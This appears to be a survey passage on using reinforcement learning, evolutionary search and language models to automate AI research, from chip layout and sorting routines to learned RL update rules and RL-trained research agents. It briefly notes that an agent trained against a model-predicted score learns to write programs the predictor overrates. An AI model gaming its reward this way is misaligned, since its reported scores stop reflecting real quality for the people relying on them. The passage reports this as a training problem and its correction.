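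Some records set using RL were soon broken. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its scheme for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95, without using a neural network.

### Sorting routines

In 2023, Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaDev, a relative of AlphaTensor that writes programs in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Each action adds one instruction to the program. The reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly and on how short or fast it is.

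AlphaDev targeted routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions instead of 18, and the one for five has 42 instead of 46. One saving came from removing a redundant step. If B is already known to be no larger than C, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B.

The maintainers of LLVM's C++ library, which programmers use worldwide, accepted the new routines. The routines sort very short lists up to 70 per cent faster, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7 per cent faster. Within two months, however, a human programmer, Cassio Neri, published a routine for sorting three numbers that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

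### The dispute over chip placement

A chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic cells. The placement of the blocks affects the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an RL policy that places the blocks. The policy starts from an empty grid, places one block at a time and receives its reward at the end, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. The reward combines estimates of wire length, congestion and crowding. According to the *Nature* paper, the method took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

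Critics asked whether it was better than older software. Simulated annealing, a common alternative, makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones as time passes. In 2022 a second group at Google, led by Satrajit Chatterjee, reported that annealing did better than RL with less computing. Google declined to publish the work, saying it did not meet the company's standards. The next year Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google hadn't released and ran it on public designs. Annealing usually scored better on the method's own reward, and human experts and a commercial tool generally produced better final layouts. Igor Markov, who works for the chip-software company Synopsys, published further criticism.

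Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 that Cheng's team had not tested their method properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which the policy practises on other chips first, used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested on older kinds of chip. Skipping pre-training is a serious omission for a method meant to improve with practice. However, Kahng's team pointed out that Google itself had reported, in the instructions with its code, that training from scratch gave comparable results on a public test design.

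*Nature* investigated the paper, let it stand, and added details of the method in 2024. Google DeepMind says that every generation of its TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's AI chips) since 2020 has used AlphaChip layouts. This is good evidence that the layouts are fit for production, but it doesn't show that RL was the best way to get them. To show that, someone would have to test RL and annealing on the same chip designs with the same amount of computing power, but Google keeps its TPU designs secret.

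Nvidia's use of RL for smaller circuits has caused less argument. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* dates its PrefixRL system to 2022. PrefixRL designs adders by inserting or removing connection points in a diagram of the circuit, and the reward measures the improvement in the circuit's size and speed. PrefixRL's best adder was as fast as one from a commercial design tool but took up 25 per cent less area. Nvidia built thousands of PrefixRL circuits into its H100 GPU.

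### Language models in chip design

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it designed with the chip company Broadcom. The project took nine months from initial design to a version ready for manufacture, and OpenAI said its models sped up parts of the work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) adds that AI helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let engineers fit more computing power on the chip.

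Neither account mentions an RL search like the one Google used for TPUs. Engineers used general language models, including some that OpenAI also offers to its users. OpenAI had used RL earlier, to train those models. In a November report, OpenAI describes similar work with GPT-6 Astra on RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set, and a collaboration with the chipmaker AMD. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the AMD project fitted about a year of development into less than five months. PPA stands for power, performance and area, the usual measures of a circuit. No second team did the same work without the models, so it is hard to say how much of the time saved came from AI.

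Researchers can also use RL to train a language model specifically for circuit design. *ChipSeek-R1* (2025) used feedback from chip-design software to reward a model for circuit code that worked and scored well on power, performance and area (PPA). On one benchmark, 27 of the model's designs beat the human-written originals on PPA.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A language model proposes programs, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which ones to build on. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions.

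In each round, AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes to the code. Google Cloud says the faster Gemini Flash and the more capable Gemini Pro share this work. The evaluator runs each new program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only correct programs with high scores go into the database. To avoid filling the database with near-copies of one program, AlphaEvolve can keep separate populations, or save the best program of each length or level of complexity.

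The language model's weights stay the same, so the search involves no RL. The search instead improves the stock of programs given to the model. This approach is much more flexible than AlphaTensor's, because an action can be any edit to a piece of code. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method, although nobody had built it specifically for matrix multiplication.

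AlphaEvolve's first large practical success was in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its spare processor capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, say they preferred it to deep RL for this task because its code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy.

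AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini. VentureBeat reports that it made one matrix multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. This is a small example of recursive improvement, because Gemini had helped to train its successors faster.

AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that a circuit the system proposed is now part of the next generation of the chips. Google also used it to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, which took two days instead of months. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced the amount of extra data written to storage by 20 per cent. These are Google's own figures, and the update doesn't report how many other attempts failed.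 AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026, according to a note added to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, so companies outside Google can now try it.

### Exact and cheap scores

Computers can check a matrix multiplication scheme exactly in a fraction of a second. If the board is all zeros, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices, and its score is the number of moves. A search can try millions of bad schemes using little compute, and an incorrect scheme cannot score well by luck. Any method that proposes reasonable schemes can therefore make progress, which helps explain why RL, evolutionary search and human mathematicians have all improved on one another's schemes.

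Running times are noisier, but a program can repeat the measurement and check correctness separately. Optimisers are harder to score, because Bello and colleagues were limited to short tests, which did not always predict how well a rule would do on other tasks. In chip placement, Cheng's team found that the reward was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's user typically provides the evaluator that scores solutions. Writing it can take far longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions.

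## Learning the reinforcement learning algorithm itself

When researchers used RL to search for networks, optimisers and chip layouts, they kept RL's own update rule as people had written it. But they can score an update rule too, by training agents with it and measuring how well those agents do. In 2016 two groups trained networks that could learn simple gambling games without further changes to their weights. By 2025 a learned rule had beaten the published human-written ones on Atari video games, and in 2026 language models were writing new rules as ordinary code.

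### Two nested loops

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wrote the two loops of meta-learning, one training an agent and the other improving its update rule, as a two-level optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, it is

η* = arg max_η E[G(θ_N)], where θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + U_η(θᵢ, eᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1

Here θ is the agent's weights, and U_η is the update rule, which uses the agent's latest experience eᵢ to change those weights. The rule has its own adjustable numbers, η. G(θ_N) is the agent's expected total reward after N updates, and E averages it over environments and starting weights. A researcher who trains an agent, changes the step size and trains another is running the outer loop by hand. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) treats such hand-tuning as a special case of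 the same problem.

Suppose the update rule for the policy that chose between a narrow and a wide digit recogniser has only one adjustable number, the step size α. Whichever network the policy tries first, the update adds 0.075α to the log-odds of picking the wide one. With α at 4, as in the earlier example, the expected reward rises from 0.750 to 0.772. The outer loop has to test whether a different α would have done better.

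Evolutionary search tunes α by trial. It trains one policy with an α of 3 and another with an α of 5, gets expected rewards of 0.767 and 0.778, and keeps the 5. A gradient method needs only the original run. Each unit of α adds 0.075 to the log-odds, and each unit of log-odds adds about 0.073 to the expected reward, so the reward rises by 0.075 × 0.073 ≈ 0.0055 per unit of α. This slope, called the meta-gradient, is positive, so α should go up. For a single number, the two methods take about the same amount of computation, but one meta-gradient calculation gives the slope for every number in the rule, even if the rule is a neural network with hundreds of thousands of them.

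A language model reads the code for the current update rule and the scores of earlier versions, then writes a new version, perhaps with a step size that shrinks during training. RL can also find a learning algorithm, by treating an agent's whole learning period as one long task and maximizing the total reward across it.

### Learning without changing the weights

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues), both from November 2016, used RL in this way. In both papers, the policy is a recurrent network. At every step it receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed.

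In RL², a trial consists of several episodes in the same environment. The network keeps its memory between episodes, but each new trial starts with a cleared memory and a new environment. A standard RL algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a whole trial. The network is not told which environment it is in, so it can score well only by using its memory to work out which actions bring reward there. After enough training, the weights contain a fast learning algorithm, and the network's activations hold what that algorithm has learned so far in the trial.

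Nobody has to program the network to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent rewarded for its total over several episodes does better if it explores early, because in later episodes it can use what it found.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems, in which a player pulls the levers of several slot machines with unknown odds. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average. Random pulling won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a strategy that mathematicians derived for such problems, won 82.8 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index won 463.7. The team then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm than the one RL had found,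 which suggests that the outer RL loop limited its performance.

The method showed the same pattern on small random environments with ten states and five actions. It beat every human-designed algorithm in the comparison when it had ten episodes to learn, but fell behind several of them when it had 100.

Wang and colleagues showed most directly that a trained network was learning through its activations. They trained a network of 48 units on 20,000 two-machine problems and then froze its weights. On 300 new problems, the frozen network lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, though more than the Gittins index. When the team removed the reward from the network's inputs and retrained it, it did no better than chance. The learned procedure can also differ sharply from the algorithm that trained it. The training algorithm needed thousands of problems to adjust the weights, while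 the network adapted to a new problem within 100 pulls.

The algorithm in these networks is hard to reuse because the agent and the algorithm are the same set of weights. Nobody can extract the algorithm and apply it to a larger network or a different kind of task.

### Learned Policy Gradient

In 2020, Oh and colleagues separated the learning rule from the agent. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a neural network that trains other networks.

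Most human-written RL algorithms depend on a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come. They usually train it by bootstrapping, which means adjusting the prediction at one step towards the reward received plus the prediction at the next step. Oh and colleagues built in neither idea. Each agent outputs a policy and a list of 30 numbers, y, that start with no meaning. The rule has to determine what the agent should use them to predict and how the predictions should affect the policy.

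LPG reads 20 steps of an agent's experience at a time, from the last step back to the first. At each step it takes in the reward, a signal for the end of an episode, the discount applied to later rewards, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and y for the current and next situations. It puts out a number π̂ and a target ŷ. The agent's weights then move in the direction

Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − c ∇D(y, ŷ)]

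Here a is the action taken in situation s, D measures how far y is from its target, and c is a constant. The first term is the policy update from the digit-recogniser example, with π̂ in place of r − b. The second term pulls the agent's predictions towards the targets. LPG doesn't take the agent's observations or its list of possible actions as input, so the same rule can train an agent in a maze or in a video game.

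The outer loop adjusts LPG with meta-gradients. It computes the ordinary policy gradient for the agent's weights, then uses the chain rule to work back through the agent's updates and find the gradient for the rule that produced them. RL therefore supplies part of the outer loop here too. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) notes that tracing every update back to the start of training would take too much memory. In practice, the calculation covers only a short window of updates, which biases the result because it misses the rule's slower effects.

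The team trained LPG on 15 toy environments, which were small grid worlds and chains of choices with a delayed reward. On most of them, the finished rule beat A2C, a standard human-written algorithm. A second version, which was given a ready-made value function and had to learn only the policy update, did much worse. The 30 numbers had come to encode something like a value function. A small network could predict the true values from them almost as accurately as from a conventional value function. It could also predict values for shorter time horizons, which the conventional function did not contain.

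LPG also worked on Atari games, although it had never trained on anything like them. Agents that learned with it outscored humans on 14 games. It did worse than A2C overall but beat it on a few games. Its Atari results improved quickly as the team trained it on more toy environments, and that trend was the main argument for trying again with far more compute.

### DiscoRL

Five years later, a Google DeepMind team with many of the same members did so and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025).

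The rule is again a neural network, which the team calls the meta-network. It processes a short stretch of an agent's experience backwards, taking in the rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's outputs at every step. Besides its policy π, the agent outputs two sets of predictions with no preset meaning: y, which depends on the situation, and z, which depends on the situation and the action. The agent also outputs two predictions that people defined, an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction about the policy.

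The meta-network puts out targets for π, y and z, and the agent's weights change to reduce

L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux]

where L_aux covers the two human-defined predictions. LPG could only push the probability of the chosen action up or down by some amount, whereas DiscoRL sets a target for the whole policy.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the rule it encodes is useless at first. A large population of agents trains with it in parallel, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how each agent's score would respond to small changes in the meta-network, then averages these estimates, called meta-gradients, to update the rule. *GREMLIN* (2026), a later project that copies this procedure, reports that each DiscoRL agent trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it.

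Meta-gradients at this scale need a great deal of memory because they involve second derivatives, which are slopes of a calculation that itself uses slopes. Software normally computes these backwards, storing intermediate results as it goes. Because the table of second derivatives with respect to the agent's weights is symmetric, Kemaev and colleagues could reorder the calculation so that part of it runs forwards, with much less to store. This cut memory use by up to 95 per cent and running time by up to a quarter. The DiscoRL team used the method.

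The team produced two rules, and named them after the number of environments that trained them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives these figures:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Atari | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 |
| Agents in parallel | 128 | 206 |
| Computing (TPUv3 cores) | 1,024 for 64 hours | 2,048 for 60 hours |
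| Atari | 13.86 | About the same |
| ProcGen | Beat published methods | Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack | Third on the 2021 challenge ranking | Better than Disco57 |

The Atari figure is an interquartile mean. Researchers rescale each game's score so that random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1, drop the top and bottom quarters of the results, and average the rest. The middle half of Disco57's results averaged almost 14 times the human reference. No published human-written rule had scored as high, including MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game it plays. DiscoRL also needed less running time than MuZero.

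Disco57 had an advantage on Atari because the outer loop had tuned it on the same 57 games. The other benchmarks, where the team froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch, are a better test of whether it is a general algorithm. ProcGen is a set of games with automatically generated levels, Crafter is a simple survival game, and NetHack is a long and difficult dungeon game. Disco57 came third in the NetHack ranking without the game-specific rewards or hand-made subtasks that people often add. These benchmarks have very different observations and actions from Atari, so the rule is useful for more than training Atari players.

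Disco103 did better still on every benchmark except Atari, where it was about level. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it came close to MuZero's record. The team concludes that more numerous, varied and complex training environments produce a better rule. The comparison between the two rules supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the environments, because Disco103 also used more agents and nearly twice the compute. Its gain on ProcGen is unsurprising, since ProcGen had been added to its training. The gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are stronger evidence of a better rule, because those environments were new to both rules.

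The predictions that started without a meaning often spiked shortly before a large reward, and they contained information about how random the policy's actions would be in the near future, so they had not simply turned into a value function. Changing later predictions changed the targets for the current step, which shows that the rule bootstraps, although nobody designed it to.

The search took about 600 million steps per Atari game to find its best rule. The paper's summary compares this to running three full experiments on each game, which is few by the standards of human algorithm design. That comparison covers only the final search, not the years of work on the method. Across all the games, the search took some 34 billion steps, according to *GREMLIN*, whose own search used 225 million steps on simpler environments.

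People still designed the agent's network, the two auxiliary predictions, the overall form of the loss and the whole outer loop. They also chose the environments, whose rewards other people had defined. Most of the evidence comes from games in which the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, whereas robots need continuous control.

DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can test the rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) uses it to train agents whose partners are learning at the same time. The rule responded to adapting partners differently from MAPPO, a human-written algorithm for groups of agents. Tuning Disco103's settings changed little, so the difference probably comes from the rule itself.

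### Comparing the outer loops

The DiscoRL team did not compare meta-gradients with evolution or language models on the same task, so their results don't show that meta-gradients are the best way to run the outer loop. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at a much smaller scale. They learned replacements for several parts of RL training, including the optimiser and the penalty that stops proximal policy optimisation (PPO) from changing the policy too much at once.

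The researchers first tried what they call black-box learning, in which the learning rule is a neural network. They mostly trained it with evolution strategies, which add random noise to the network's weights, test each variant and move the weights towards the variants that did well. They used meta-gradients only for LPG (Learned Policy Gradient). They then tried distillation, training a second network or fitting a short formula to copy the first network. Finally, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini a human-written algorithm and had it propose improved code. They did not evolve formulas directly because that would take too much compute for RL. The search that found the Lion optimiser had tested 30,000 formulas in a single run.

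For the PPO penalty, the language model's rules did worst on the tasks used in the search but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For a simple optimiser with eight inputs, its rules did clearly best on both. It failed badly on an optimiser with about 20 inputs, many of them unusual, such as a measure of how inactive each neuron had become, and much of the code it proposed did not run. For a recurrent version of the same optimiser, its rule did well on new tasks but was nearly identical to Adam, its starting point. The team could not use the language model for LPG because no human-written rule of the same form existed to start from.

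| Method | New training runs needed | Speed of search | Readable by people | Copes with complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Many | Slow | No | Best |
| Distillation into a same-size network | None | Slow | No | Well |
| Distillation into a smaller network | None | Medium | No | Well |
| Distillation into a formula | None | Medium to slow | Partly | Badly |
| Language model proposals | Few | Fast | Yes | Moderately |

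Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend language models for rules with few, familiar inputs and a good starting point, and black-box learning for complicated rules. They learned each rule only once, so luck could explain some of the differences. The language model's rules also had the advantage of a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment. o3-mini is an old model by late 2026, so its trouble with unfamiliar inputs may no longer be typical.

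### Update rules written by language models

Two projects from 2026 gave stronger models more freedom. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 write complete update rules. An evolutionary algorithm chose which rules to keep, and the models then rewrote one part of a rule or combined two rules. The team banned several standard techniques, including bootstrapping, to encourage new ideas.

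Testing took most of the time. Each candidate rule trained agents in five environments with five random seeds each, and the search ran for ten generations of about 30 hours each on four GPUs. GPT-5.2's best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69 on the search's scale from 0 to 1, while Claude's scored 0.37 to 0.47. The team took only GPT-5.2's rules further.

RL researchers would recognize the outline of the better known of the two winners. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, uses it to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, it scored 248, against 95 for PPO. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it scored 1,604, far below the 4,595 of soft actor-critic (SAC), a human-written algorithm for continuous control. These figures use the best policy from each training run, which favors the new rules because their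 performance often dropped before the run ended. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of known mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update.

*RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from working code for three human-written algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). It divides each algorithm into five components, such as the part that scores errors or the part that encourages exploration. A language model first rewrites one component at a time, with more attempts going to components where changes have helped, and later revises several together.

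To save computing, the search tests every candidate for 50,000 steps, the better ones for 200,000 and only five finalists for the full million. This took about 87 GPU-hours for 230 candidates on one set of tasks, compared with an estimated 1,330 to test them all in full. However, the search may discard a rule that starts slowly but would have finished well.

The search improved the average score on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40 per cent for SAC, 84 per cent for PPO and 32 per cent for DQN. But much of the gain came from starting with weak code. When the team repeated the search on nine tasks from good open-source versions of SAC, the median gain fell to 2.6 per cent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised the score of the team's own version from 5,094 to 9,054, while the unmodified open-source version scored 11,002.

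The largest gain, a 363-fold increase on a robot pushing task, is the least informative because the original score was almost zero and the new one varied enormously between the three random seeds. On a similar task, the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9.

The most convincing result is that separate searches kept finding the same changes. In 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, the language model had replaced the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors, so one bad estimate does less damage. Losses of this kind are common in DQN, but the searches had found a real weakness in the starting code. Li and colleagues also tried four of the programs on other tasks. Three improved on the original algorithm in six or seven cases out of eight. The fourth did so in only two, because its code contained fixed step counts that suited the task it came from.

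Both projects use language models and evolution to search for RL algorithms. DiscoRL has stronger results, but its rule is a large network that people can only partly interpret. A language model writes its rule as code that an engineer can read, correct and copy into another program, which may matter more in practice than stronger results if the gains are small.

### Feeding learned rules back

LPG beat the kind of algorithm that had trained it, at least on its toy environments. An obvious next step would be to use a learned rule in the outer loop to find a better one, but none of these projects reports doing so. People designed the outer loops of LPG and DiscoRL, and those loops stayed the same throughout the search. Li's search comes somewhat closer, because each round starts from the best program so far and gives the language model notes on what worked before. However, the language model's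 weights and the method of choosing between programs do not change.

Language models could also close the loop, since companies train them with RL and they can now write RL rules. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes agents that look for better rules for training language models. They start from GRPO, a human-written method that samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The agents' variants were used to train a language model, which was then tested on mathematics. Some variants did better than GRPO and some did worse. As far as is publicly known, no company has used a machine-written rule to train a model that it released.

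The computation required is one likely reason. Kemaev and colleagues call it an open question whether meta-gradients can work for networks with billions of weights. Using a language model to write the rules avoids that problem, because this method requires only a final score for each rule. But every score requires training another language model, and tests on small models can mislead, as they did in architecture search.

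## Training language models to do research work

As language models took over the search for new designs, RL became the usual way to train them. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This teaches it what research code looks like, but not whether the code works. RL adds a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The approach became famous with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which was trained on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. Researchers have since used RL to train models on parts of AI research.

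### One training step

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that language models have since been used to try to improve. If the task is to write a program that recognises leaf species in photographs, for example, the reward is the program's accuracy on images the model never sees.

The model attempts the task four times from the same instructions. It writes each attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks every token at random from a probability distribution, so the attempts differ. A scorer then runs the four programs, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, give the formula for this comparison, called the advantage:

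Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the four programs score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, then μ is 0.70 and σ is 0.158.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.26 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.63 |
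| 4 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.26 |

The update makes every token in attempts 3 and 4 more likely and every token in attempts 1 and 2 less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Zoph and Le trained their controller with the same rule but used a running average of its rewards as the baseline, which was fair because the controller worked on one task. A language model trains on thousands of tasks, and a score of 0.6 may be excellent on one and poor on another, so GRPO compares only attempts at the same task. It also limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token, and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

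If all four programs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens when a task is so easy that every attempt succeeds, or so hard that every attempt fails.

### Slow experiments and long attempts

A computer can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but an experiment in AI research usually requires training a model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 196 seconds each time an agent ran its code on a set of machine learning contests. At that speed, eight attempts with 20 runs each take almost nine hours of machine time for one task in one training step. Buying more GPUs helps less than it does with mathematics, because each experiment needs its own machine time, whereas a GPU can write many attempts at once in little more time than one takes (Yang, Sarwar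 and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*).

Zhou's team at Meta made the experiments smaller. Language models turned 60 contests into 848 invented ones, with similar structures but new subjects and only 50 to 200 examples each. The program that generates the data links it to the right answers by a hidden rule, so the program can still score entries exactly. The average run fell to 14 seconds, which cuts the nine hours to about 38 minutes.

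Yang and Sarwar's team skipped most of the experiments and had a second copy of the agent's language model read each program and predict its score. Random errors in the predictions tend to cancel out over many attempts, but bias doesn't, because the agent learns to write whatever kind of program the predictor overrates. The team therefore ran about 10 per cent of the groups of programs, used the results to correct the predictions, and gave those results more weight when the predictions were poor.

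For an agent with 9 billion parameters, this method cut computing from 1,174 GPU-hours to 349. The agent's average position in unfamiliar contests rose from the 10th percentile of human entrants to the 22nd, still below most of them. Training on real runs alone raised it to the 19th percentile, and training on uncorrected predictions raised it to the 16th.

Lessons from past experiments can help a model predict the results of later ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested this on more than 2,600 experiments that had used 171,000 GPU-hours. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results by 0.27.

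Slow experiments also distort what the model learns. Training usually runs on many machines in parallel, and in an hour one machine can finish 60 one-minute experiments but only six ten-minute ones. The one-minute experiments therefore contribute ten times as many updates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) saw an agent settle on a simple text classifier that ran in less than a second, although slower methods scored better. They multiplied each update by the experiment's running time, which cancels the imbalance. The agent then found better, slower methods, but it still drifted towards fast ones over time.

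Long attempts cause a different problem. An agent may take dozens of actions before it gets a score, and as with Zoph and Le's controller, rewarding a success makes the wasted steps more likely along with the useful ones. One remedy is partial credit. Zhou's reward, for example, gives 0.3 for a valid entry and more for matching the median human or a medal winner. Cai and colleagues avoid long attempts during training by saving every unfinished program as a new task, so the model practises one step at a time.

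### Writing faster GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Faster kernels make training and experiments cheaper. Writing kernels is also well suited to RL, because a computer can quickly check a kernel's output and measure its speed.

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 230-billion-parameter ByteDance model to write CUDA kernels. They assembled 6,000 practice tasks, many of them chains of up to five standard PyTorch operations. In each attempt, the model could write, compile, time and revise its code over up to 150 turns.

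The reward has four levels. An incorrect kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel is more than 5 per cent faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's automatic optimiser by that margin. If the reward were the speed-up itself, a few huge values could dominate the training, because some operations are much easier to speed up than others. When the team tried that reward, the trained model beat the automatic optimiser on 60.4 per cent of the 250 test tasks, compared with 96.8 per cent with the four levels.

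The same model reached 27.2 per cent before training, and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best general models at the time, reached 66.4 per cent. On average, the trained model's correct kernels ran 2.1 times as fast as the optimiser's.

RL achieved this only after the team had trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. When they first tried RL, performance collapsed after 17 training steps. GPU kernel code makes up less than 0.01 per cent of the text that models learn from, so the model gave many of the necessary tokens tiny probabilities, and small rounding errors in those probabilities caused large errors in the updates. The imitation stage fixed this. Without it, the model beat the optimiser on only 49.8 per cent of tasks before training collapsed.

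Other groups have changed what the model practises. *DICE* (2026) first trains the model to fill in the core of a half-written kernel, then to write whole kernels. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) trains a single model to write kernels, record the tricks that worked, and choose which of them to use on the next task.

### Machine learning contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, has supplied many of the tasks for training research agents. In a typical contest, entrants receive a dataset and submit predictions, which a program scores against hidden answers. MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark, turns 75 of these contests into tests for agents and awards medals based on how an agent's score compares with the human leaderboard.

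In 2025, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang used RL to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on each of 12 contests, for one to three days on eight GPUs. On average, the trained model scored 22 per cent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received instructions but no further training. The comparison favours RL because each copy had practised on the contest used to test it, and the team reported the best of 128 final attempts, graded by the same program that had supplied the reward.

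Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test on 22 contests outside the training set. A 30-billion-parameter model won medals in three of them before RL and in six afterwards. One smaller model went from three to five, and another from four to five. With so few contests, luck may explain part of these gains. The gains also depended on the scaffold. With the AIDE scaffold, the largest model won three medals both before and after training.

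The team also trained copies of the models to imitate solutions by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This added two medals for the largest model and none for the two smaller ones. The copies also adapted poorly to an unfamiliar scaffold and a different set of contests, where the largest produced a valid entry only 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for the model trained by RL.

Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by choosing more carefully what the model practises. For each saved program, they multiply the spread of its recent rewards, σ, by the room left for improvement, 1 − μ, and the model practises most often on the programs with the highest values. The four leaf programs would give 0.158 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05, whereas a task on which every attempt scores 0.95 would give zero because its rewards have no spread.

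On the same 22 contests, the 30-billion-parameter model won medals 27.3 per cent of the time before training and 51.5 per cent afterwards. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model to begin with, won 56.1 per cent. Ordinary GRPO with the same number of training steps raised the smaller model's rate to only 34.9 per cent, and training it to imitate successful attempts raised it to 36.4 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of practice tasks.

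*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a similar agent, trained to draft, debug, improve and combine solutions, and presents it as a step towards recursive self-improvement. An agent that does well in contests contributes to recursive self-improvement only if it then helps to build a better successor.

### Replicating published research

Most research has no leaderboard, so *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. Its agent, Faraday, receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to reproduce the figure, usually with a smaller version of the experiment. Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, delegates most of the coding to GPT-5.5, a much larger model, through OpenAI's Codex tool.

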